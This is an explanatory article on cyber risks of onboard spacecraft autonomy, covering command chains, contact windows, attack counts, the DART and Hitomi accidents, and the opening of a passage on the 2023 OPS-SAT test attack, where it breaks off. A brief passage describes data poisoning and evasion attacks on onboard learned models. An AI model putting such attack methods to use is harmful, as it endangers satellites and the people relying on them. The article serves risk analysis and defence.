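# Cyber risks of onboard autonomy in spacecraft and satellites

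## How spacecraft are controlled, and what changes when software decides on board

People operate spacecraft by radio and almost never touch them after launch. Operators on Earth send a spacecraft instructions, and it sends back measurements of its own condition, which are nearly all the information the operators have about it. For most of the space age, people on the ground also made nearly all the decisions. They now leave a growing share to *onboard autonomy*, software on the spacecraft that chooses and carries out actions without waiting for a command from the ground. Some of this software relies on machine learning, in which a program learns its behaviour from examples or trial and error rather than following rules an engineer wrote. Calling all of it "AI" causes confusion because much of it doesn't use machine learning.

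Autonomy complicates *human oversight*, people's ability to see what the spacecraft is doing, understand it and change it in time. Because software can act within a fraction of a second, an attacker who takes it over or feeds it false information might do lasting damage before anyone on Earth notices. How seriously to take this risk depends on how commands reach a satellite, how often it is within reach of an antenna, and what attackers have managed to do so far.

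### From the control centre to the flight software

Space engineers divide a space system into segments. The space segment is the spacecraft. The ground segment is the control centres, antennas and networks on Earth that operate it, and the user segment is the modems, dishes and receivers that customers use.

A *telecommand* is an instruction to the spacecraft. An operator in the control centre writes it (for example, turn ten degrees at 14:05 or switch on the second heater), often tests it on a simulator, and sends it over a network to an antenna, which may be on another continent and belong to another company. The antenna transmits it to the spacecraft, where a receiver decodes the signal and checks that the command is well formed and, on carefully designed spacecraft, that it carries cryptographic proof that it came from the operator. The *flight software*, the programs that run the spacecraft,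 then executes the command or stores it for later. *Telemetry*, the data the spacecraft sends down, such as temperatures, voltages and pointing angles, travels the same route in reverse.

The cryptographic check mainly protects the radio link. An attacker who breaks into the control centre may be able to send commands with the operator's own keys, and the spacecraft will obey them. In Journal du Net's *Cybersécurité* (2026), Antoine Hautin, vice-president of the French cybersecurity association Pôle d'excellence cyber, says the remote takeover of a satellite is unlikely today. But he thinks attackers could compromise the ground end of the command chain, including the VPN links (encrypted tunnels through ordinary networks) between antennas and control centres.

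The chain also works only part of the time, because an antenna can reach a spacecraft only while the spacecraft is above the horizon. A period when the two can exchange data is called a *contact window*. A satellite 500 kilometres up circles the Earth in about 95 minutes and stays in view of any one antenna for less than twelve minutes at a time. An antenna near the pole can reach a satellite in polar orbit on every lap, while one in central Europe can reach it on only a handful of laps a day, with gaps of many hours. Operators can get more windows by renting more antennas or relaying signals through other satellites, but a small operator with one or two stations is out of contact for most of the day. Geostationary satellites avoid these gaps because, at 36,000 kilometres, they keep pace with the Earth's rotation and stay permanently in view of the same antennas.

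For spacecraft farther from Earth, distance matters more than the horizon. Radio waves travel about 300,000 kilometres a second. Mars is roughly 55 to 400 million kilometres away, so a signal takes between 3 and 22 minutes to get there, and a reply takes just as long to come back.

Because operators are so often out of contact, even a conventional spacecraft has to handle some failures on its own. It does this through *fault protection*, often called FDIR (fault detection, isolation and recovery). If a gyroscope's readings stop making sense, the onboard logic can switch to a spare. When the problem is serious or has no ready remedy, the logic puts the spacecraft into *safe mode*, a minimal state with the instruments off, the solar panels towards the Sun and a basic radio link open. Safe mode doesn't repair the fault, but it gives operators time to respond, and the spacecraft can enter it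 without approval from the ground. No older generation of spacecraft left every decision to the ground, so the comparison that matters is between different kinds and amounts of autonomy.

### Fixed rules, planners and learned models

Fault protection is the clearest example of autonomy by *fixed rules*. If a reading stays beyond a set limit for a set number of seconds, the software carries out a prescribed response. On 4 July 2015, ten days before its flight past Pluto, NASA's New Horizons probe accidentally overloaded its main computer by compressing pictures and storing the flyby commands at the same time. The fault protection switched to the backup computer and put the probe into safe mode, and the ground lost contact for more than an hour. Signals took about nine hours to make the round trip, so nobody on Earth could have responded in time. The probe relied instead on rules that engineers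 had written years earlier, without any machine learning. It resumed its scientific work by 7 July.

A *planner* is given goals, such as taking certain pictures, keeping the battery above a set level and finishing by a deadline. It searches for a sequence of actions that satisfies all of them, and searches again when circumstances change. NASA's Remote Agent did this aboard the probe Deep Space 1 in May 1999, using a model of the spacecraft that engineers had built by hand. On the second day it stalled and failed to shut down the ion engine as planned, because a timing bug had left two parts of the program waiting for each other. Extensive testing on the ground had missed the bug. An ion engine pushes very gently, so the extra thrust did no harm and engineers had time to respond. They stopped the experiment, worked out what had happened and ran a new one later the same week.

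A *learned model* gets its behaviour from training data or from practice in simulation. In July 2025, NASA's Jet Propulsion Laboratory reported a test on CogniSAT-6, a briefcase-sized satellite. The satellite tilted forward to view the ground ahead, an onboard model identified clouds, and the software decided within about 90 seconds whether and where to point the camera, without human involvement. On 30 October 2025, a University of Würzburg team tested a learned attitude controller, the program that keeps a spacecraft facing the right way, on the small satellite InnoCube. The controller, a neural network trained in simulation, turned the satellite to a new orientation by driving its reaction wheels (spinning discs that turn the spacecraft as they speed up or slow down). The test lasted about nine minutes and fitted inside a single contact window, which is sensible for a first test but provides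 little evidence about how such a controller behaves over months without supervision.

The practical difference between these kinds of software is how much engineers can check beforehand. They can list fixed rules and test them one by one. A planner can combine actions in more ways than anyone can test, though each step still follows from a description someone wrote. A learned model has no such description, so engineers mainly have to try many inputs and check the outputs. The simpler kinds can still be attacked. Someone who can fake a temperature reading can trigger a fixed rule, and may well find that easier than misleading a neural network.

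### Kaczmarek's claim

AI allows space missions to make more decisions with less human oversight, according to a CNBC article on threats to spacecraft, excerpted in Slashdot's *Spacecraft Face 'Sophisticated and Dangerous' Cybersecurity Threats*. NASA, for example, uses it to choose scientific targets for planetary rovers. Sylvester Kaczmarek, whom CNBC interviewed for the article in November 2024, argued that reduced oversight could make such missions "more prone to unexplained and potentially calamitous cyberattacks". The quoted words are the reporter's paraphrase, so the adjectives deserve little weight.

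Kaczmarek also has a commercial interest in the issue. CNBC identified him as chief technology officer of OrbiSky Systems, while the space magazine ROOM, for which he wrote a longer version in 2025, lists him as the company's founder and chief executive. OrbiSky specialises in AI, robotics and cybersecurity for aerospace, and stands to sell more if spacecraft operators share his concern. This is a reason to examine his argument rather than accept his conclusion on authority.

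Kaczmarek (2025) writes in *AI cybersecurity* that "a compromised autonomous system could execute damaging actions before ground control can intervene", and that signal delay makes this worse. Kaczmarek also argues that flaws are hard to repair. Most satellites cannot be reached after launch, so their hardware stays unchanged. A weakness that software cannot fix may therefore last as long as the mission, and satellites often stay in service for more than fifteen years. Software repairs are slow as well, because the uplink is narrow, onboard memory and processing power are limited, and a failed update can do damage of its own.

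When a spacecraft malfunctions, its operator might never find out whether a bug, a cosmic ray or an intruder was to blame. Even the developers of a deep neural network may be unable to say why it gave a particular output. Radiation corrupts data in spacecraft electronics, and the symptoms can resemble those of an attack. The operator also has no way to take the spacecraft apart afterwards.

Much of this applies to any satellite, however little it decides for itself. The lack of physical repair and the slow software updates long predate machine learning. Autonomy lets a spacecraft act faster, and machine learning makes its decisions harder to understand. Kaczmarek's article describes no actual attack on an onboard model and gives no probabilities; it mostly discusses what could happen. Its example of a learned model that has flown is the European Space Agency's Phi-sat-1, which filtered out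 cloudy pictures before sending the rest to Earth. If an attacker had fooled that filter, the satellite's owners would have lost some pictures. The article makes a reasonable argument that onboard models are exposed to attack, but the disasters it describes involve models that control engines or robotic arms, which the model on Phi-sat-1 did not.

Of the attacks on learned models that Kaczmarek's article distinguishes, two matter most here. *Data poisoning* corrupts a model's training data or training process so that the model later behaves wrongly. It happens on the ground during development, possibly years before launch. ENISA's *Space Threat Landscape* (2025), a study of commercial satellites by the European Union's cybersecurity agency, treats development as a stage of a satellite's life with its own threats. An *evasion attack* changes a model's input, but not the model itself, so that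 it gives a wrong answer, for instance by altering what a navigation camera captures.

*Spoofing* is the older and broader technique of feeding a system false signals or data that it accepts as real. Computer Weekly's *As space gets crowded, cyber threats from jamming to stalker satellites loom* describes the common form, in which fake signals cause GPS receivers to calculate the wrong position or time. Spoofing can work on a receiver that has only conventional software and no learned model. The categories can overlap, since an attacker may also craft a false signal to defeat a particular model.

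One of Kaczmarek's examples of evasion seems weaker than the rest. He imagines radio signals that resemble valid telecommands closely enough to trick an AI system that validates commands. A cryptographic check tests whether a command carries the right proof, however closely it resembles a valid one. The scenario is therefore a good reason not to replace such checks with a learned model, but it has little bearing on spacecraft that keep them.

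### Time to harm and response time

Whether ground control can intervene before the damage is done is a matter of comparing two durations. *Time to harm* is the time between the start of a fault or attack and damage that nobody can undo. *Response time* is the time people need to receive the data, understand it, decide, and get a correcting command to the spacecraft. If both clocks start when the trouble starts, people can correct an error only if

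response time < time to harm.

A satellite in low Earth orbit that relies on one polar ground antenna might have a ten-minute contact window on each orbit, followed by 85 minutes of silence (round figures, for illustration). If something goes wrong five minutes after a window closes, nobody can know about it for the next 80 minutes. Once the telemetry arrives, the engineers need two hours to find the cause and prepare a command they trust. Another window has passed by then, and they must wait 70 minutes for the next.

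80 + 120 + 70 = 270 minutes, or four and a half hours.

Faster engineers would help only up to a point. If they recognised the problem in five minutes and sent the command within the same window, the response would still take 85 minutes, nearly all of it spent waiting. With a single antenna in central Europe and a fault at the start of a long gap, the wait alone could last many hours.

Suppose a fault turns the solar panels away from the Sun and the battery lasts six hours. A ground team that needs four and a half hours to correct the fault can still save the satellite. But if the software starts firing the thrusters because it has a false position, and the fuel will run out in twenty minutes, even the best ground team can't save it.

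For Mars, assume a distance of 225 million kilometres, which means 12.5 minutes each way, and an antenna that is always free. The same two hours of diagnosis give

12.5 + 120 + 12.5 = 145 minutes.

That wait is shorter than the one in the low Earth orbit example. Operators can shorten the wait near Earth by paying for more antennas and relay satellites, but nothing can shorten the 25 minutes of signal travel. It is also generous to assume that an antenna is always free, since Mars missions share a few large dishes and a rover on the surface usually depends on orbiters passing overhead. Some events end before controllers on Earth can respond. When NASA's Perseverance rover landed in February 2021, its descent took about seven minutes, while the signal delay was more than eleven. By the time word reached California that the descent had begun, the rover had been on the ground for about four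 minutes.

Autonomy can change either side of the inequality. Safe mode lengthens the time to harm, perhaps from hours to weeks, giving people a chance to respond that they would not otherwise have had. Software with authority over engines can shorten it to minutes. An attacker who can falsify the telemetry can also deliberately lengthen the response time by keeping engineers from starting their diagnosis, whereas an accident lengthens it only by chance. The inequality applies whether the software learned its behaviour or was programmed by hand. Learning matters mainly because diagnosis is likely to take longer when nobody can tell by inspecting the program why it acted as it did.

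### What attackers have done so far

The most consequential publicly known cyberattack on a space system hit equipment on the ground rather than a spacecraft. According to The Space Review, Russian government operatives attacked KA-SAT, a satellite internet network belonging to the American company Viasat, on 24 February 2022, about an hour before Russia invaded Ukraine. They got in through a badly configured VPN device on the ground and released AcidRain, a program that wipes a device's memory. It disabled about 30,000 user terminals across Europe, according to Kaspersky figures cited in the Turkish news report *Kaspersky modern uzay güvenliği raporu yayımladı*. The attack disrupted Ukrainian military communications. Infosecurity Magazine's *Why Space Infrastructure's Biggest Cyber Risk Never Leaves the Ground* reports that it also cut off remote monitoring and control of some 5,800 wind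 turbines in central Europe, though the turbines kept turning.

The satellite itself kept working throughout. Contact windows didn't matter because KA-SAT is geostationary, and the incident didn't involve onboard autonomy or machine learning. It does show how physical access helps recovery, because Viasat could ship tens of thousands of replacement modems to its distributors. Operators can't replace hardware this way on a satellite whose memory an attacker has wiped.

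In the best recent count of attacks on the space sector, Clémence Poirier, a senior cyberdefence researcher at the Center for Security Studies of ETH Zurich, found 407 cyber operations in 2025 by searching hundreds of Telegram channels, criminal forums and other open sources (*Space Sector Faced More Than One Cyberattack Per Day in 2025*, 2026). The journalist Maldonado reports that none of them touched a satellite in orbit (*407 ciberataques al sector espacial, ninguno contra un satélite*, 2026).

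The count needs careful interpretation. Kaspersky cites just over a hundred recorded incidents from 1957 to the early 2020s. Part of the jump is surely real, given the wars since then. Via Satellite's *The Space Sector Under Cyber Fire in the US-Israel-Iran War* (2026) reports more than 67 incidents during the war between Iran and Israel in June 2025 alone. Another part probably comes from more thorough searching. Searches of Telegram channels and forums turn up attackers' public claims, some of them false, but miss attacks they keep secret. Victims also keep incidents quiet. According to Infosecurity Magazine, operators routinely record them as anomalies, contractors handle them discreetly, and military cases are classified.

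The zero for satellites in orbit is the hardest number to interpret. At a June 2026 webinar covered in Via Satellite's *Space Sector Faces 400% Surge in Cyberattacks Amid Iran War, Experts Say* (2026), Poirier said there are almost never reports of attackers entering through the spacecraft. She said this may be because such attacks don't happen or because satellites lack the onboard detection that would reveal them. At the same event, Norm Laudermilch, head of information security at the satellite imagery company Vantor, said attackers have little reason to go through the spacecraft when going through people and ordinary computer systems is much easier. If he is right, the zero is poor evidence that spacecraft are hard to break into, and it could change quickly once ground systems are better defended.

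Some older cases came close. In 2008 somebody interfered twice with Terra, a NASA satellite that observes the Earth. According to a commission that reports to the US Congress on China, the intruder completed every step needed to command the satellite but did not send a command. "Never" would therefore be too strong for the whole history, even if it fits 2025.

No confirmed attack on an AI model aboard a working spacecraft has become public. No recorded attack in 2025 reached a satellite, so none could have manipulated software running on one. Data poisoning is a possible exception, because it would happen on the ground before launch and might go unnoticed for years. Reports on "AI cyberattacks" in space are usually about attackers who use AI as a tool. Pultarova's *An AI cyberattack could trigger a satellite apocalypse* quotes researchers at CR14, an Estonian cybersecurity centre, who think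 an AI-led attack could cause havoc in orbit within two years. It also cites Poirier's statement that there was no known AI-enabled attack on space systems so far. At the webinar in June, Laudermilch already held AI partly responsible for the growing scale and complexity of attacks. These statements are about the attackers' software, not about whether a satellite that decides for itself is easier to attack.

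### Acting when people cannot

The case for autonomy and Kaczmarek's case against it both start from the fact that people often act too late. Wang (2025), in the survey *Space AI*, argues that neither purely manual control nor rigidly preprogrammed behaviour is adequate for many coming missions, because of communication delays, uncertain surroundings and urgent decisions. Wang's examples include rovers that avoid hazards on Mars and large constellations that rely increasingly on automatic collision avoidance. The number of satellites matters as much as distance, because a company with thousands of them cannot assign an engineer to each. Kaczmarek accepts most of this. He lists docking among the tasks where keeping a person in the loop is impractical, counts automatic fault recovery among the benefits of AI, and asks for limits on what the software may do, independent monitoring and a reliable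 way for people to override it.

Removing autonomy would not restore oversight. A satellite that waits for orders and receives none for 80 minutes is unsupervised for that time, and waiting is the wrong choice if it is heading for a collision or a dead battery. For accidents, autonomy is therefore fairly clearly better wherever operators would take longer to respond than the harm would take to occur, provided the software acts on correct data.

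Whether onboard autonomy helps or hurts in an attack depends on what the attacker has access to. An attacker with access to the control centre and its keys can do great harm to a satellite that executes every command it receives, and an onboard rule that commands cannot override, such as one against emptying the fuel tank, would help. An attacker without the keys can do little to such a satellite beyond jamming its radio. But if a satellite steers by its cameras and GPS receiver, that attacker may be able to make its software fire the thrusters by feeding it a false image or position, without sending a telecommand.

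## DART and Hitomi: two spacecraft that acted on wrong data

NASA's DART ran into another satellite in April 2005, and the Japanese X-ray observatory Hitomi spun until it broke apart in March 2016. Investigators traced both accidents to design faults and human error. Neither spacecraft relied on machine learning, and their software followed rules and equations that engineers had written. In both cases, the software acted on wrong data about the spacecraft's own motion, and the damage was done before anyone on the ground intervened. An attacker who could feed in false data would rely on the same weakness.

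### DART's approach to MUBLCOM

DART (Demonstration of Autonomous Rendezvous Technology) was designed to find MUBLCOM, an ageing military communications satellite, manoeuvre around it at close range and leave again within 24 hours, without help from the ground. It is unrelated to the DART probe that NASA crashed into an asteroid in 2022. According to NASA's *Overview of the DART Mishap Investigation Results*, the spacecraft could not receive commands, which suited a demonstration of autonomy. Its software design came largely from the Pegasus rocket and consisted mainly of a timed sequence of fixed commands.

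DART had two ways to locate MUBLCOM. At long range it compared the readings of GPS receivers on the two satellites. At short range it used a sensor that bounced laser light off reflectors on MUBLCOM. Between 500 and 200 metres this sensor would give only MUBLCOM's direction, and inside 200 metres it would also give the distance.

Navigation software keeps a running estimate of position and speed, and corrects it with each new measurement. In its simplest form,

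new estimate = predicted value + gain × (measured value − predicted value).

The *gain* is a number between 0 and 1 that sets how closely the software follows its sensors. When the gain is near 0, the software mostly keeps its own prediction. DART's team lowered the gain shortly before launch and, under pressure to keep the launch date, did not test the change properly.

If DART's estimate and its measurements drifted too far apart, the software discarded the estimate and restarted from the main GPS receiver's figures. That receiver's speed reading was wrong by about 0.6 metres per second. This was well within the 2 metres per second of error that the software was supposed to tolerate, but left uncorrected it adds up to 108 metres over three minutes. The gain was too low for the measurements to correct the estimate, so the two drifted apart again and the software reset with the same wrong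 speed. This cycle repeated about every three minutes throughout the mission.

The team already knew about the bug but never installed the fix, because most members thought the software didn't use that speed reading. Simulations before launch could not reveal the problem because the simulated receiver measured speed perfectly. SpaceNews (2006) reported that American export rules had also made it hard for the builder, Orbital Sciences, to talk freely with the British company that made the receiver.

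DART kept firing its thrusters in response to these wrong figures and used up its compressed nitrogen much faster than planned, but it still got close to MUBLCOM. Its program would start measuring distance with the laser sensor only if DART passed through an imaginary sphere, 6.3 metres in radius, at a point 200 metres behind the target. DART missed the sphere by less than two metres, so the sensor continued to supply only the direction of MUBLCOM. This was dangerous because DART could aim at the other satellite with growing accuracy without a reliable figure for its distance.

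DART had a collision-avoidance function, which activated 83 seconds before impact, or about 125 metres from the target if DART was already moving at its final speed. But the function used the same position and speed data as the guidance system, so it could not compute an effective escape manoeuvre. At the moment of collision, DART was closing on MUBLCOM at 1.5 metres per second, while its navigation data showed it 130 metres away and retreating at 0.3 metres per second.

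Both satellites survived. The collision pushed MUBLCOM into a higher orbit and caused an automatic reset, after which it worked again. DART's computer had overestimated its fuel use and registered the tank as nearly empty when about 30% of the fuel remained. It began the retirement manoeuvre less than four minutes after the collision, before anyone on the ground knew that the two satellites had collided.

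Ground staff had noticed irregularities in the navigation during the first eight hours of the flight, before the close approach began. As DART left its waiting position, 40 kilometres behind MUBLCOM and 7.5 kilometres below it, they saw it using far more propellant than expected and realised that the mission would probably end early. The collision came nearly eleven hours after launch. That left roughly three hours, which would probably have been enough to send a prepared command to abandon the approach. But DART had no command link, so the staff could not intervene.

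NASA released a ten-page summary of its DART investigation but withheld the full 70-page report under the export rules, so outsiders can't check the details of the navigation software. According to the summary, the accident would not have happened if any one of its immediate causes had been absent. Scott Croomes, who led the investigation, told SpaceNews that "this almost worked". Both statements fit a chain of small faults better than a single gross error.

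### How Hitomi started turning

Unlike DART, Hitomi could receive commands and had a team to send them. The Japanese space agency JAXA launched the 2.7-tonne observatory on 17 February 2016 into an orbit 575 kilometres up, where it circled the Earth every 96 minutes. Japan spent 31 billion yen on the project, about 280 million dollars, according to Spaceflight Now's *Attitude control failures led to break-up of Japanese astronomy satellite*. The mission was supposed to last three years but lasted less than six weeks.

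The fullest account is JAXA's *Hitomi Experience Report* (2016). Hitomi worked out which way it was facing from two instruments. Gyroscopes measured how fast it was turning, many times a second, but with a small steady error that builds up over time. A star tracker, a camera that recognises patterns of stars, measured the direction itself, more slowly but without that build-up. The software compared the two to estimate the gyroscopes' error, and then subtracted it:

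calculated rotation = gyroscope reading − estimated gyroscope error.

Shortly after 03:00 Japan time on Saturday 26 March, Hitomi began a planned turn from the Crab nebula towards a distant galaxy. The turn ended at about 03:22, while the satellite was out of contact with the ground. The Earth was in the star tracker's field of view, so the tracker stayed on standby until 04:09. When it came back a minute later, the software restarted its estimates with a high gain. The designers had chosen a high gain so that the satellite would settle quickly and have more time for observing. The high gain made the estimated gyroscope error jump to a large value until star tracker readings brought it down again. The same jump had followed earlier turns without causing harm.

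This time the star tracker lost its lock on the stars almost at once. The estimated error stayed at 21.7 degrees an hour, when the true figure was about 0.3. Leaving the 0.3 aside, a motionless satellite has a gyroscope reading of zero, and

0 − 21.7 = −21.7.

The software therefore calculated that Hitomi was rotating when it was not, and the reaction wheels it used to stop this rotation set the satellite turning. Once the gyroscopes read 21.7 degrees an hour, the software calculated a rotation rate of zero and showed Hitomi as still and on target, although it was making a full turn about every sixteen hours.

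By about 04:14 the star tracker was working again and supplying the correct direction, but the software rejected it. Hitomi's designers had written a rule that if the star tracker and the software's own estimate differed by more than one degree, the software would use its estimate. They wanted to keep occasional bad star readings from spoiling the satellite's aim, knew that the gyroscopes normally drifted very little, and expected people on the ground to step in if something unusual happened. At 21.7 degrees an hour, a gap of one degree opens in less than three minutes, so the rule already excluded the star tracker's readings when it recovered and continued to exclude them.

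The tracker had lost the stars because its threshold for detecting bright stars was still set to the default value, and too few stars in that patch of sky met it. JAXA's engineers had seen 19 other irregularities in the two trackers since launch, and planned to adjust the threshold after 26 March. The second tracker was not in use because its settings weren't ready either. Even in normal two-tracker operation, the software would not have switched to it, because changing trackers slightly disturbs the satellite's aim.

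### Why no alarm sounded, and what safe mode did

Hitomi also carried a Sun sensor that would have shown the solar panels turning away from the Sun, but the fault protection did not use it. The sensor measured angles accurately only up to 20 degrees, while normal observations could take the satellite up to 30 degrees from the Sun. The project team worried that the sensor would trigger safe mode needlessly and interrupt the science. Instead, the fault protection checked a Sun angle that the attitude software had calculated from the wrong estimate.

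The designers considered two other automatic alarms. One would have responded when the software stopped using the star tracker, and the other when the Sun left a wider field of 41 degrees. They adopted neither and made human oversight part of the fault protection instead. The satellite would report how many star readings in a row it had failed to use, and people on the ground would deal with the problem. JAXA (2016) states in the Japanese edition of its report, dated 31 May, that nobody told the operations team what it was supposed to do.

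An alarm based on the Sun sensor might well have saved the satellite. If Hitomi had started with its panels square to the Sun, it would have drifted past 41 degrees in under two hours, at about 06:00. According to JAXA, an alarm triggered by the Sun angle would have put the satellite into a safe mode that steers with the reaction wheels. That mode would have switched to a backup computer and cleared the wrong estimate.

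Instead, Hitomi's reaction wheels slowly sped up past their limit. Reaction wheels gradually gather momentum, which Hitomi normally shed with electromagnets that push against the Earth's magnetic field, but this did not work properly while the satellite was facing the wrong way. The fault protection system then classed the wheels as failed and switched to a different safe mode, which steers with thrusters. In this last-resort mode, the satellite should stop rotating, find the Sun, turn slowly with its panels in the light and wait for instructions.

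Hitomi's thruster settings had been wrong since 28 February, when the spacecraft extended a six-metre boom carrying some of its instruments. This changed how its mass was distributed, and JAXA and its support company had decided three days earlier to update the thruster settings at the same time. The company's operator had to copy numbers from one software tool into another and make the negative ones positive. The operator had never done this job before and didn't know about the sign change, and there was no manual because both tools were meant for their developers. A colleague who should have tested the new settings in a simulator was asked only verbally and didn't understand that they needed checking. JAXA ordered the upload without confirming that anyone had tested them.

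With the minus signs left in, the thrusters pushed the satellite in the opposite direction to the one the software commanded. If the software commanded a negative push to slow a positive spin, the thrusters sped the spin up. The faster Hitomi turned, the more braking the software commanded, which made it turn faster still. JAXA calculated that the solar panels would break off at about 150 degrees per second, 600 times the spin rate that safe mode was supposed to end with.

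Hitomi was out of contact when this happened, so the account of its last half hour rests on simulations, which showed that the faulty settings could spin the satellite fast enough to tear off its panels. The fault analysis accompanying JAXA's May 2016 status report, *Ｘ線天文衛星ASTRO‐H 「ひとみ」の状況について（その2）*, could not rule out a hit by a small piece of debris. But the wrong numbers in the thruster settings are documented, and telescopes later found the largest fragment spinning once every 5.2 seconds. The simulated sequence explains both the slow drift in Hitomi's telemetry and the fast spin afterwards, which makes it by far the most likely explanation.

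### Three contact windows and six and a half hours

JAXA estimates that the fault began at about 04:10 and that the satellite broke up at about 10:37, which makes the time to harm about 6 hours and 27 minutes. The American military estimated that the break-up happened at 10:42, give or take eleven minutes. Hitomi passed over a ground station three times between the fault and the break-up.

| Window (Japan time) | Station | Condition in the telemetry | Time left at start of window |
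|---|---|---|---|
| 03:02–03:13 | Uchinoura, Japan | Normal | Before the fault |
| 05:49–06:02 | Maspalomas, Spain | Wrong attitude, low power, unusual temperatures | 4 h 48 min |
| 07:31–07:44 | Maspalomas, Spain | Wrong attitude, unusual temperatures; no solar power because the satellite was in shadow | 3 h 6 min |
| 09:52–10:04 | Mingenew, Australia | Wrong attitude, low power, unusual temperatures; wheel momentum at 112 of a permitted 120 units | 45 min |
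| 16:40–16:50 | Mingenew, Australia | No signal | After the break-up |

The third column lists what the satellite sent down. As far as anyone has established, the staff saw none of it during the three windows. Since 17 March JAXA had used its overseas stations only to measure the satellite's distance, and nobody monitored the telemetry during those passes. The control group had also shrunk after the first days of the mission, from more than twenty JAXA staff to a little over ten. JAXA recognised that something was wrong at 16:40, when Hitomi did not respond, six hours after the satellite had broken apart.

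Scientific American's *What Killed Japan's Hitomi X-Ray Satellite?*, written by a JAXA researcher, gives a gentler account, reporting that controllers overlooked a warning flag. According to the article, they sent the faulty thruster settings after Hitomi had entered safe mode, which would make the upload a failed rescue attempt. JAXA's own chronology places the upload four weeks earlier, and no rescue took place.

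A rescue might have been possible. If engineers had watched the 05:49 window and needed two hours to find the cause and prepare a command, they would have been ready at 07:49. The next window would have closed five minutes earlier, so they would have had to wait until 09:52. The response time would then have been 5 hours and 42 minutes, 45 minutes less than the time available. The wheels were almost at their limit by then, so engineers would have had to choose the right command, and sending the satellite into its thruster-based safe mode would have been a mistake. A prepared instruction to enter the wheel-based safe mode, sent before 06:02, would have had a much better chance.

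These figures assume that the overseas stations could send commands at short notice, which they probably could, because JAXA had run round-the-clock command operations in February. Under the March routine, however, JAXA sent commands only from Uchinoura, which ruled out a rescue even though the orbit allowed one. The satellite's next pass over Uchinoura was due at 23:39, giving a response time of nineteen and a half hours, three times the time to harm.

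DART's staff could see trouble but had no way to respond, and Hitomi's staff weren't watching when they could have intervened. A contact window allows oversight only if someone reads the telemetry, recognises the problem, and has the means and authority to respond before the window closes.

The English and Japanese versions of JAXA's report disagree on when Hitomi switched to safe mode. The English version places the switch during the last Australian contact window, when staff could in principle have observed it, but the Japanese version states that the satellite had not switched by then. Diagrams in both versions put the change to thruster control between 10:06 and 10:10, a few minutes after contact ended. That timing is consistent with the wheel readings, which were high at 10:04 but still within the limit.

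### Safeguards that share data, and a last resort nobody had tried

DART's collision avoidance and Hitomi's check on its Sun angle both took their input from the software whose errors they were supposed to catch. A wrong estimate therefore both created the danger and disabled the protection against it. More checks using the same estimate would not have helped, because they would all have had the same error. Runtime assurance, in which a simple program checks each action of a complex one, has the same weakness. A checker that reads a false position will approve a manoeuvre that is safe only from that position.

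Both agencies chose a separate source of information as the remedy. NASA's investigators recommended that future spacecraft of this type carry collision sensing "completely independent" of the main navigation sensors. JAXA decided that when star tracker data are unavailable, its satellites should judge their attitude from measurements such as the Sun sensor's output or the power from the solar panels. Solar power is attractive because measuring it takes no extra instrument, and Hitomi's had already fallen visibly by 05:49.

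A separate sensor can raise false alarms, and each one can mean losing a day of observations, so it was reasonable for Hitomi's designers to try to avoid them. A separate sensor also helps only if the software uses its data. From 04:14, Hitomi had an independent instrument giving the correct answer, but a rule excluded it. Always accepting sensor data would also be unsafe. DART's software accepted a faulty GPS speed at every reset, which kept restarting the problem. If an instrument that appears healthy disagrees with the software's estimate for an hour, there is reason to doubt the estimate too. It therefore seems more sensible to limit how long the software can keep rejecting a sensor, a principle JAXA adopted after the Hitomi accident.

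Hitomi's other fault was in the settings for thruster control, which the satellite used as a last resort. Before launch, engineers had tested thruster control in simulation with settings for the boom folded and for the boom extended at the end of the satellite's life. The settings in use on 26 March had been calculated while the satellite was in orbit, from the actual performance of the thrusters, and nobody had ever run them. Mistakes in the modes a spacecraft uses every day tend to show up quickly, but this one went unnoticed for 27 days and took effect when no further safeguard remained.

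Safe mode normally gives operators more time, but on Hitomi it left them with less. The satellite had drifted for almost six hours without damage before safe mode fired the thrusters, which destroyed it in about half an hour. Safe mode has rescued many spacecraft and is still worth having, but an untested one can be more dangerous than the fault that triggers it. JAXA now requires engineers to send up only settings that were verified before launch, or to test them on a simulator first.

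### What an attacker would still have to do

These accidents show what can happen once a spacecraft's control software contains wrong data, but they are not evidence that an attacker could put the data there. DART's wrong speed came from its own receiver. To reproduce that error from outside, an attacker would have to transmit counterfeit GPS signals that reached a satellite in orbit at the right time and were accepted by its receiver. Hitomi's wrong estimate arose inside its own computer. Gyroscopes don't take in radio signals, so an attacker would have needed to run a program on board or send the satellite commands, and anyone with that much access would have simpler ways to destroy it.

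Both losses also needed several faults to coincide. DART's chain of resets would have stopped if its team had kept the original gain. Hitomi's software would probably have settled, as it had after earlier turns, if the star tracker had held its lock for a few more minutes. An attacker would have to know of such a chain in advance, which takes detailed knowledge of the particular spacecraft. In these two cases the faults coincided by chance, but most of the many missions flown didn't fail this way.

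In other respects an attacker would have an easier task. DART's error was less than a third of what the requirements allowed, so false data can do damage without looking absurd. The failure analysis before launch covered navigation components that stopped working, but not ones that kept working with slight errors, which is the condition an attacker tries to create by spoofing. Independent sensors also protect less well against an attacker than against accidents. Two unrelated instruments rarely fail in the same way at the same time by chance, but an attacker can try to deceive both, although this makes the attack harder.

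Hitomi's wrong thruster settings, which did not come from a sensor, are the closest parallel to an attack. The satellite's own control centre sent them as a legitimate command, so they would have passed a cryptographic check. An intruder who had taken over the control centre could have sent the same settings deliberately, and they would likewise have had no visible effect until the satellite used them. Testing every new setting in a simulator would catch both mistakes and sabotage, provided the intruder hadn't compromised the simulator too.

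## The 2023 test attack on the European satellite OPS-SAT

At a conference in Paris in April 2023, four researchers from the French defence and electronics company Thales explained how they had planted a false picture aboard a satellite in orbit and turned the satellite away from its target. They did this deliberately, with permission from the satellite's owner, the European Space Agency (ESA), whereas the wrong data aboard DART and Hitomi was accidental. They exploited weaknesses in ordinary software, and neither ESA nor Thales mentions a learned model.

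### A satellite for other people's software

OPS-SAT was about 30 centimetres high and flew from December 2019 until it burned up in the atmosphere in May 2024. ESA built it for testing new control software, because hardly anyone will risk an expensive working satellite to do that. Outside teams could run their programs on it for free, and ESA (2024) counts more than 284 experiments by 134 teams from 26 countries.

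Engineers divide a satellite into a *bus*, which keeps it running and includes the main computer, power supply and command radio, and a *payload*, the equipment for its mission. Normally the bus controls the payload. OPS-SAT's payload included an experimental computer ten times more powerful than any other on an ESA spacecraft, with access to a camera, a GPS receiver and equipment for turning the satellite. According to ESA's mission description, *OPS-SAT*, the payload could take control of the entire satellite while the bus monitored it, ready to take control back at any moment. But ESA kept the experimenters' own programs out of the control layer, the software that manages the payload's equipment.

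### What the Thales team did

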